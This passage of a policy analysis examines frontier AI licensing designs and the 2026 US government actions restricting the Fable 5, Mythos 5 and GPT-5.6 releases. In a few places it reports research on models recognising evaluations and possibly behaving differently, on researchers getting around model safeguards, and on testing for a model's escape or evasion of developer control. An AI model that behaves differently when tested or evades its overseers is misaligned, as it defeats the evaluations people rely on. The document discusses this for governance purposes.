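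The bill gives verifiers a good reason to speak up about problems. A verifier can lose its license if the models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. But the developer hires the verifier, and ARI would not let a private body judge whether safeguards are adequate at all. ARI would let accredited private verifiers share only the work of checking compliance, and only once the government had certified that enough of them existed. Trahan's revision would add audit duties for AI systems that help build new models, according to Politico's reporting as summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

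The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, relies on the companies themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page document. Each company promises internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The controls are supposed to keep models from hacking into systems, the kind of failure that occurred in July. The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, and the signatories will develop standards among themselves, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

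A licensing law could turn the accord's four promises into license conditions with little rewriting. It would need to add the features that make the British regime work: approval of the responsible executives, a duty to send the auditor's findings to the regulator, and penalties for ignoring those findings, up to loss of the license.

### How supervision could fail

Supervisors who depend on a few companies for information, and may hope to work for them later, can come to share the companies' views. ARI proposes to rotate examiners, restrict moves between the regulator and the developers, and pass verifiers' fees through a government fund. It would also cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from any one developer, though a verifier with five equal clients would still get a fifth of its income from each.

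Capture is hard to prove, but there are signs of it. The regulator never refuses an application or attaches a demanding condition, its standards always match what companies already do, and the problems it finds stay unfixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at comparable banks, according to the Fed's own review. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to act. ARI wants to copy a different program, the one for the largest banks, but supervisors in either program need to make banks fix the problems they find. A frontier regulator should publish how many findings are open and how old they are, without revealing anything that would help a thief.

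ARI thinks that the government can keep enough expertise and that its main shortage will be of people to do all the examinations. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, assumes that regulators start with limited expertise and limited access to information. The difference matters because private verifiers can relieve a shortage of examiners, but if few people understand frontier models at all, licensing verifiers will mostly move the same people between employers. The FRONTIER Act as introduced creates a new office to run the system without authorizing money or special pay for it. Signs of a shortage would include unfilled technical posts, examinations that end after the model is in use, and a regulator that cannot repeat a developer's own tests and has to accept the results.

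A fitness test can also turn into a check on paperwork. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but Schuett and colleagues warn that they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight while urgently building up the regulator, then adding specific rules as knowledge improves. This depends on their assumption that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them. If regulators can't judge those practices well, almost any practice will pass under broad principles, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might then be better.

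Signs of box-ticking would include safety frameworks that all read alike and serious incidents at companies with clean reports. The best protection is to test a firm's safeguards directly. Under the Bank of England's CBEST program, accredited testers attack the live systems of important financial firms using real attackers' methods. An AI regulator could have testers try to steal dummy model weights, or simulate a model's escape during an evaluation and time how long staff take to notice.

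The last danger is that licensing protects the companies already at the frontier, through the cost of compliance and their influence on the standards. Britain's experience with banks gives this worry some support. In 2010 Metro Bank became the first new high-street bank there in more than a century, though high start-up costs and customers' habits also kept newcomers out. In 2013 regulators began letting new banks open with a restricted license, which allows them to take only a small amount of deposits while they finish building their systems.

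Smaller AI companies already complain about favoritism. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes an August meeting at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other leading companies. The regulator should publish the criteria for a license so that a newcomer can tell in advance whether it qualifies. A provisional license could let Tarn, the invented laboratory with $2 billion of investors' money and no revenue, train up to a set size while it builds up its security team.

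A licensing law also needs a rule for existing companies. The leading laboratories will already be operating when the law takes effect, and a legislature will not want to shut them down while the regulator reviews their applications. But if the law simply grants them licenses, only newcomers will have to pass the test. Britain faced this problem in 2014, when a new regulator took over consumer lending. The regulator gave tens of thousands of existing lenders interim permission on the condition that they apply for full authorization later. A frontier AI law could do the same, with a fixed end date for each interim license.

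If licensing is protecting incumbents, small applicants will wait longer than large ones, more of them will withdraw before a decision, and established companies will lobby for stricter entry requirements. A lack of new licensees is weaker evidence of protection, because the price of chips may keep most companies from building frontier models whatever the law requires.

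## Licensing each training run or model

The purpose of a model license is to find out whether a developer's next model will be dangerous, which a regulator does not learn by examining the developer's security and management.

Choosing when a developer must get permission is difficult. Before training, nobody can measure what the model will be able to do, so a regulator has to rely on a forecast. After training, testers can measure it, but some of the risk has already arisen, because a thief can copy the weights and the developer can use the model inside the company. A law can reduce the problem by requiring permission at several points, or gates.

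*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a detailed scheme modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft designs. A Federal AI Administration would oversee each model through five phases: ideation, before training, training, "compliance showing and finding" (the testing and review of the finished model) and post-deployment. The developer would have to pass a gate to move from one phase to the next. The scheme would cover any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold no model had passed when the proposal appeared.

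The gates in the table differ slightly from those phases, because *Certified Safe* has no separate gate for internal use.

| Gate | Evidence that can exist | Evidence that cannot exist yet |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Design, data, planned compute, site security, forecasts from earlier models | Any measurement of the model |
| During training | Tests of checkpoints, compared with the forecasts | Abilities of the finished model |
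| Before internal use | Tests of the finished model in isolation | Its behavior with lasting access to company systems |
| Before release | Full test results, the regulator's own tests, records of internal use | Its behavior with millions of users and with tools not yet invented |
| After a major update | Tests of the old and new versions, incident reports | Its behavior in uses that the update makes possible |

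### Before training

The ideation phase screens out small projects. The developer discusses its plans informally with the regulator and reports how much compute it intends to use. Projects above the compute threshold continue, and the regulator could also require a slightly smaller project, or one with an untried design, to continue.

The developer then applies for a training authorization. A board of independent machine-learning experts and senior officials reviews the application, which must cover:

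- the model's design and training data, and how the developer plans to offer it
- a timeline with the number of operations for each stage of training
- forecasts of the model's performance at successive checkpoints, with a margin of error
- safety measures strong enough for somewhat greater abilities than the developer expects
- the security of every data center and other site that will hold the weights.

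Inspectors can check the safety measures and the sites before the run begins. They could also certify a data center in advance, at a level based on how capable an attacker it could resist.

The forecasts are much weaker evidence. Developers make them with scaling laws, formulas fitted to earlier models that estimate how accurately a model will predict text, given its compute and data. Better prediction usually brings greater ability, but the formulas don't show when a model will become able to do a particular task, such as finding flaws in a bank's software. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that its method may miss abilities that emerge suddenly. It also assumes that pretraining takes the vast majority of the compute, which has become less true. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Formulas fitted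 to pretraining do not predict what reinforcement learning will add.

The scheme gives developers a reason to forecast carefully, because a developer that forecasts too high has to pay for security it does not need, and one that forecasts too low may have its run paused by the regulator. But the regulator could accept wide margins for unusually novel models, so the forecasts would be a weaker constraint on the models it knows least about.

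A training license can therefore approve only the precautions around a run. Many of those precautions apply to the whole company, so a firm license already covers them. A law with both kinds of license could let a licensed firm begin a run within agreed limits once it had filed its forecasts, and keep the full review for runs that exceed those limits.

### During training

At each checkpoint the developer tests the unfinished model and compares the results with the forecasts. Tests that take few resources can run often and the full set less often. If a result falls outside the margin, the developer has to revise its forecasts and may have to tighten security. The board could also pause the run, for example if a model equaled the best existing models a third of the way through training and was likely to improve much further.

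These are the first real measurements, but somebody could steal the checkpoint's weights. A pause is also expensive, because the chips sit idle unless the developer has other work for them. A law that gives the board this power should set a deadline for deciding whether the run may continue.

During the same months, the regulator and the developer would agree on a "certification basis", the list of requirements the finished model must meet, and on the tests for each. In aviation, such a list can be specific. From a set point after takeoff, a two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent, and its emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes. For the Airbus A380, the FAA added 32 special conditions, including one on the stairways between decks.

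No comparable list of requirements exists for AI. *Certified Safe* does not attempt one, and says a sufficient list would probably be longer than the whole proposal. It calls for requirements that are specific, testable and complete, but warns that very specific requirements can leave gaps while giving an illusion of safety. Until someone writes the list, there is no fixed standard to apply at the later gates.

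### Before internal use

*Certified Safe* treats internal use as deployment, so a developer would need authorization for it. A model used only by trusted employees might face lighter requirements on matters such as bias. But authorization would come only after the finished model had been reviewed, and a developer that wanted the model for its own research would be tempted to start using it sooner. Outsiders would find this hard to notice.

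A separate approval would let the regulator decide sooner and on narrower grounds. By this time testers have the finished weights and can examine the model in isolation, but they can't learn how it will behave over several weeks with access to the company's code and computers until it is used that way. The license could therefore widen access in steps, first allowing the model to read code, then to write code that a person reviews, and later to run experiments on its own. The regulator would examine the logs before each step.

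The law would also have to distinguish testing from use, since testing a model means running it. The training license should set conditions for tests, because the break-in at Hugging Face began in one. The license should also stay in force until another replaces it. Otherwise a finished model could be unlicensed for weeks.

### Before release

Before release, the developer runs the agreed tests and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The regulator has full access to the weights. It repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which ones, and can add its own private tests. Similarly, FAA pilots fly a new aircraft to check the manufacturer's data.

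If the model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model or ask for a narrower permission, such as release to selected customers. A changed model must repeat a large share of the tests, so developers would often prefer the narrower permission. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "model deployment card" listing the permitted uses and required safeguards, and any other deployment would be illegal.

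When a developer seeks a license for a trained model, the regulator has more evidence than at any other stage but less power to prevent harm by refusing, because the weights stay on the developer's computers. A law should state whether the developer must delete a refused model, may store it in a certified data center, or may keep using it internally. The regulator also needs to know that customers are getting the model it tested. A cryptographic fingerprint would show whether the weights had changed, but inspectors would need access to the machines that serve customers.

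In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published on the legal website Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, a regulator could enforce the conditions of a model license, but it could equally enforce duties that involve no license. Their argument therefore does not settle whether developers should need permission first.

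### The comparison with drugs

*Certified Safe* borrows more from aircraft certification than from drug approval, the more familiar example. Congress first required American drug makers to submit evidence of safety in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a chemical used as antifreeze killed more than 100 people. Companies now test a drug on people in several phases, and the Food and Drug Administration then takes 6 to 10 months to review the results.

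Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubted in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying this system would suit frontier models. A drug company seeks approval for a fixed compound, while an AI product is hard to define. The FDA knows roughly which harms to look for, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some AI harms. Those harms may also reach people who never used the model, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. Carpenter and Ezell did not reject approval altogether, and thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

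Besides preventing harm, approval can give consumers confidence in products they cannot easily judge for themselves, as Carpenter, Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff argued in 2010. A hospital choosing an AI system is in that position. But that confidence is justified only if the tests are reliable, and a model, unlike a drug, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### When a changed model needs a new license

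*Certified Safe* proposes a model license that would not need regular renewal. Instead, the developer would periodically repeat its capability tests, using the newest methods for drawing out a model's abilities. It would also report incidents and admit inspectors. Before retraining a released model to fix a safety problem, the developer would notify the regulator, which could require more tests while customers kept using the model. The number of tests would depend on how significant the change was, which is hard to judge.

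Drug and aircraft rules have clearer categories. A company needs the FDA's approval before it makes a major change to how it manufactures an approved drug. It notifies the agency of a moderate change and can include a minor one in an annual report. Since December 2022, makers of medical devices have been able to submit a plan of future changes and then carry them out without a new application. AI developers could submit similar plans, for example to retrain a model every month within stated limits, run a fixed set of tests each time and stop if a result exceeds a set score.

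The FAA treats most changes to an aircraft as amendments to the existing certificate, which can hide how much has changed. It approved the Boeing 737 MAX as an amendment to a 1967 design, although Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. *Certified Safe* praises the FAA for only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, a count that excludes both crashes because they happened abroad.

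The EU's test for a company that adapts someone else's model depends mainly on compute. Under guidelines from July 2025, the company generally takes on the duties of a model provider if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. That is easy to count, but a small amount of fine-tuning can strip a model of its safeguards. A licensing law should require a new license when a change:

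- raises the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities by more than a set margin
- removes or weakens a required safeguard
- gives the model much more access to tools or lets it act with less supervision
- makes the weights public.

The developer should measure each change against the last version the regulator approved. If it measured against the previous version, many small changes could add up to a new model without triggering a review. Urgent security repairs should take effect at once, and the developer should report them afterwards.

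One base model can also support many products, such as a chatbot, an agent that writes and installs software, and a service that other companies adapt for their customers. *Certified Safe* proposes regulating the model but not the systems that developers build on it. This spares the regulator thousands of applications, but the same model can be far more dangerous with network access than without it. The FAA approves aircraft engines separately, but an aircraft with an approved engine still needs its own certificate. A law could similarly license the base model for stated kinds of use and require a second approval only for products outside them. If the regulator later found a fault in the base model, it would have to choose between suspending every product built on it and leaving the faulty model in use.

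### Would approval be too slow?

Suppose Tarn, the invented laboratory, releases a new version every six weeks and the regulator takes 60 days to review each one. Tarn would fall further behind with every version and have a reason to hold back safety improvements along with other changes.

*Certified Safe* proposes saving time by planning the tests while the model trains and reviewing results as they arrive. Automated tests are also cheap to repeat, unlike clinical trials. This might keep a first approval to a few weeks, but Tarn's updates would still need a change plan agreed in advance.

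The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a Senate bill, would set a 90-day deadline for review. A deadline helps only if the law specifies what happens when the regulator misses it. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects abroad, off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the clock. In 1962, Congress changed the law to require explicit approval. If an AI law treated silence as permission, the burden would shift back to the regulator, which would have to object in time to stop a model.

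Some delay would be worthwhile. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given testers only days for some evaluations, compared with several months in the past. Even a short statutory review would have given them more time.

The usual objection is that American developers would fall behind if they had to wait and Chinese developers did not. Martin and Kelly's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. That supports licensing in both countries, but an American licensing law without a Chinese counterpart would need a different defense.

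### Are the tests good enough?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports much of this objection. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. A model that recognizes a test might behave better in it than in real use, though the experiment did not show that models do so. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by an international panel of experts, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that test results before release did not reliably predict what happened afterwards.

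Basic quality control of benchmarks is also weak. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford reviewed 445 AI benchmarks in 2025 and found that only about one in six used statistical tests to compare models. Without such tests, a license could depend on a small difference in scores that is due to chance.

*Certified Safe* calls a requirement untenable if there is no reliable test for it and won't be one soon. A requirement that a model must never deceive its operators would fail that standard today, which is a serious problem for the paper. So a regulator can't yet certify that a frontier model is safe the way the FAA certifies that an airliner can climb.

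A regulator can still make useful decisions, because finding a dangerous ability is stronger evidence than failing to find one. A model that helps testers plan a biological attack has that ability, but if it doesn't help, the testers may have prompted it badly or the model may have held back. When tests find a dangerous ability or cannot rule it out, the regulator can assume the model has it and ask how well the safeguards work.

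Testers can measure safeguards better, though not perfectly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had examined. But the expert time needed to defeat the protections against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A regulator that demanded unbreakable safeguards would refuse every model. It could instead require that safeguards take a minimum amount of expert effort to defeat and raise that minimum over time, although any starting figure would be somewhat arbitrary.

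Weak tests are therefore a reason to grant limited permission first, widen it as evidence from use arrives, and keep the power to withdraw it. They are also a reason not to tell the public that a licensed model is safe.

### The Senate draft on blocking models

In September 2026, Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would let the government stop AI releases. The reported terms did not include a license. Their draft revised a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had introduced in 2023, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

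Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes the terms Reuters obtained from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who would run the safety tests.

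The power would apply only at release, and developers would not need approval to release a model. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, which would shift part of the burden to developers. The power would work much better if developers also had to notify the government before release, since officials cannot block a model they do not know about.

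The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) objects to giving officials this kind of broad discretion, because they could use it against companies whose models produce content they dislike. It prefers a hearing before a judge and a clear numerical threshold for catastrophic risk, which it says Anthropic's draft bill attempts to set. CNA reports that the draft would allow blocking only for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading its developer's control. Requiring a court order protects companies from abuse but leaves the burden of proof with the government. A license puts that burden on the company, so an official who dislikes the company need only find its evidence insufficient. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would limit that risk without shifting the burden to the government.

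*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By September 29 the Senate talks had stalled, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In late November he was hoping for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

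Democrats will then control the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair it, has proposed enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). Such an audit could block a release if the law required the developer to pass it first. But Democrats are divided on licensing, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Lau and colleagues count 56 Democratic seats, so the party would need at least four Republican votes, and President Trump could still veto the bill.

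## How the United States controlled model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked two AI models under a 2018 export law, and OpenAI held back a new model at the White House's request. No statute required the developers to get permission before release, so the government was controlling individual models without any of the procedure a licensing law would provide. In September senators were still debating whether the government should be able to block a model.

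### An order that disclaimed licensing

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump planned to sign an order on AI security on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a weaker version on June 2, according to a summary by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

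The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems, and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the process to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners.

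Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. But it does not stop an agency from imposing such a requirement under another law, and section 5 preserves the agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

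At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The government has not published it, but Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving either model to any foreign person, wherever that person was. Bloomberg also reported that the letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

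Export controls usually require a company to get a license before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. They can also apply inside the United States, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as a "deemed export". Lutnick's letter therefore covered a Canadian customer in Chicago and Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

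Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license. The Commerce Department often sends such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this one's breadth unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the legal basis for the controls is open to doubt. The Commerce Department treated the model itself as controlled technology, although an earlier rule had covered only model weights. It also treated remote use of the model as an export. Its export bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and a pending bill would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that Congress thinks the bureau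 lacks that power. The department based a requirement covering foreigners from every country partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. Challengers have few other grounds, because the 2018 law exempts export control decisions from the statute that usually governs judicial review of federal agencies.

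The letter also went through less review than a license application would have. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, told a House hearing that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval, S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

### The disputed evidence

The government's concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it tried eight other models, some much weaker, and that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

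Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others shared its view. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's claim that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

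Kessler told the House hearing that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Kessler and Anthropic are describing the same tests, the department restricted a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly. Outsiders cannot tell whether it had a better reason without seeing the government's evidence.

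### How access returned

Anthropic and the department negotiated for 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline. On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

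In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time but blocks more harmless requests as well. It promised government testers computing power for their research and earlier access to its most advanced models.

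Lutnick can reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the exact terms of those commitments are secret, and that the June 30 letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Each letter reduced or removed the need for a license rather than granting one. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, so other developers cannot learn from the case what a successful application would contain.

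### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case involved no published order. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), dated June 26, OpenAI says it had shown the government its new models and was starting with "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. It says it had told the government who the partners were, and adds that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

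The day before, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) had reported, citing one unnamed source, that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy made the request. It described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration would approve customers case by case.

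OpenAI's announcement confirms only that it gave the government a list of names, which is a disclosure. If officials could also strike names off the list, they were licensing access to the model.

On July 7 Axios reported, again citing one unnamed source, that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release. Reuters could not verify the report (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026). OpenAI then said it had received a green light from government leaders, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). OpenAI released the models to the public on July 9. That day Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC about a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

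There is good evidence that OpenAI waited for clearance and changed its product to get it. There is no public evidence that the government could have legally stopped the release, or that it threatened to. The voluntary framework could not have supplied the rules either, because it did not exist yet. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* attributes this information about the framework to OpenAI executives, who spoke to reporters in June.

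### The framework nobody outside has read

On August 3 the White House said its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but it did not publish the framework or disclose the testing metrics (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

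The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner listed what remained unclear at that point, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect safety testing, since Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

In the fall the administration put more weight on what Trump called "tremendous self-policing" (quoted in Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). On December 3 officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord in September. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). None of these steps requires a government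 decision before a release. A federal task force that Trump announced on October 4 is due to report in early February on AI's risks and opportunities.

### Compared with a designed license

| Question | Executive Order 14409 | Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the government define which models it covered? | Only through a classified threshold | It named two models | It made a request about one model family |
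| Were the criteria public? | No | No | No |
| Was there a deadline for a decision? | No | No | No |
| Did the developer get written reasons? | The order does not require any | Legal grounds, but no technical details, according to Anthropic | None published |
| Could the developer appeal? | The order creates no enforceable rights | The letters offered no appeal | No known procedure |

When a control names a specific model, its developer knows exactly what is covered, but other developers get no guidance. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether other public models had the same ability and whether the department had judged them all by one standard. They also asked what criteria would have to be met to restore access and who would decide (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

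A classified threshold is better because it could at least apply equally to every developer. But a new company can learn whether its model is covered only by asking. The threshold also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall below it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

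Under the order, the government may have the model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to trusted partners. The order does not specify when, or on what condition, the developer may then offer it to the public.

Both cases ended quickly. OpenAI's preview lasted 13 days and Anthropic's models were off for less than three weeks, both much shorter than the 90 days in one Senate licensing bill. But that speed depended on the attention of cabinet secretaries and on daily talks with one company at a time. The same officials could not do this for every release by every developer, and a small company might not get a meeting with them.

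The government did have a reason to act fast and in secret. If the flaw in Fable 5 had been serious, publishing the details would have helped attackers. A licensing law could allow for this by letting the regulator suspend a model at once, while requiring it to give the developer the technical evidence in confidence within a day or two and to hold a hearing soon afterwards. The regulator could publish a summary of its reasons once the developer had fixed the problem.

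Five Democratic senators asked the administration for much of this in an August 3 letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They wanted it to explain its standards and timelines, and how a company could rebut the evidence and appeal. They also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer, even informally, to change a model, and how they record those instructions. Altman said OpenAI had made many changes, and the next developer would benefit from knowing which ones.

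Another weakness was that the government stopped Fable 5 three days after release, when customers had already built it into their work. Anthropic says it had worked with the government to test the safeguards in the weeks before launch, but those tests did not produce a decision that either side could rely on. A model license would have forced officials to raise their objections before release. It would still need an exception for dangers that someone discovers later, as the Amazon researchers did.

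Both companies had published their own designs that June. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI's design would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline. Anthropic's design, published two days before Lutnick's letter, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) repeated that the government should have this power, but under a transparent and fair statutory process.

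### Whether this was licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though it concedes that no single step did. The administration decided what standards models must meet, who could have them early and when the public could have them. The paper argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary only in name, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

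He worries most about abuse. A president could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back a company while a competitor in which his family had invested went ahead. He offers no evidence that either has happened. But the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labeled a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the export controls were part of that fight. A secret process makes such a suspicion hard to confirm or rule out.

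Conner accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to subject that power to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

The administration says it does not approve releases. The order disclaims licensing, the framework is voluntary, and the accord leaves the companies to police themselves. The government required only Anthropic to seek a license and then withdrew that requirement, so its position is formally consistent. But when a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, he answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". This gives companies good reason to wait for approval, whether or not the law requires it.

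A license is usually defined as permission required before an activity, with the burden on the applicant. The controls on Anthropic meet this definition only in part, because they required permission after release and only for foreign users. OpenAI waited for permission before release, but no known rule required it to. De facto licensing is a reasonable description of those two cases. Whether it also describes what has happened since August depends on how developers use a framework that the public cannot read.

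The senators also object on economic grounds that customers who fear losing access without warning will turn to Chinese models. They cite the share price of one Chinese laboratory, which roughly doubled after June 12. The increase shows what investors expected, but showing that customers switched would require usage data.

A licensing statute would not by itself prevent a repeat. Unless Congress prohibits it, the Commerce Department could send an is-informed letter to a developer whose model had just passed its licensing review. The statute should make its own suspension procedure the only way to restrict a licensed model inside the United States, including for foreign nationals who live there. Export controls could still apply to users abroad and to the data centers that serve them. Models with published weights need separate rules.

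## Setting a compute threshold and counting against it

A licensing law, unlike the Commerce Department's controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, should let every developer work out for itself, before it starts, whether it needs permission. Most legislators who have written such a test have used a compute threshold.

### Why lawmakers count operations

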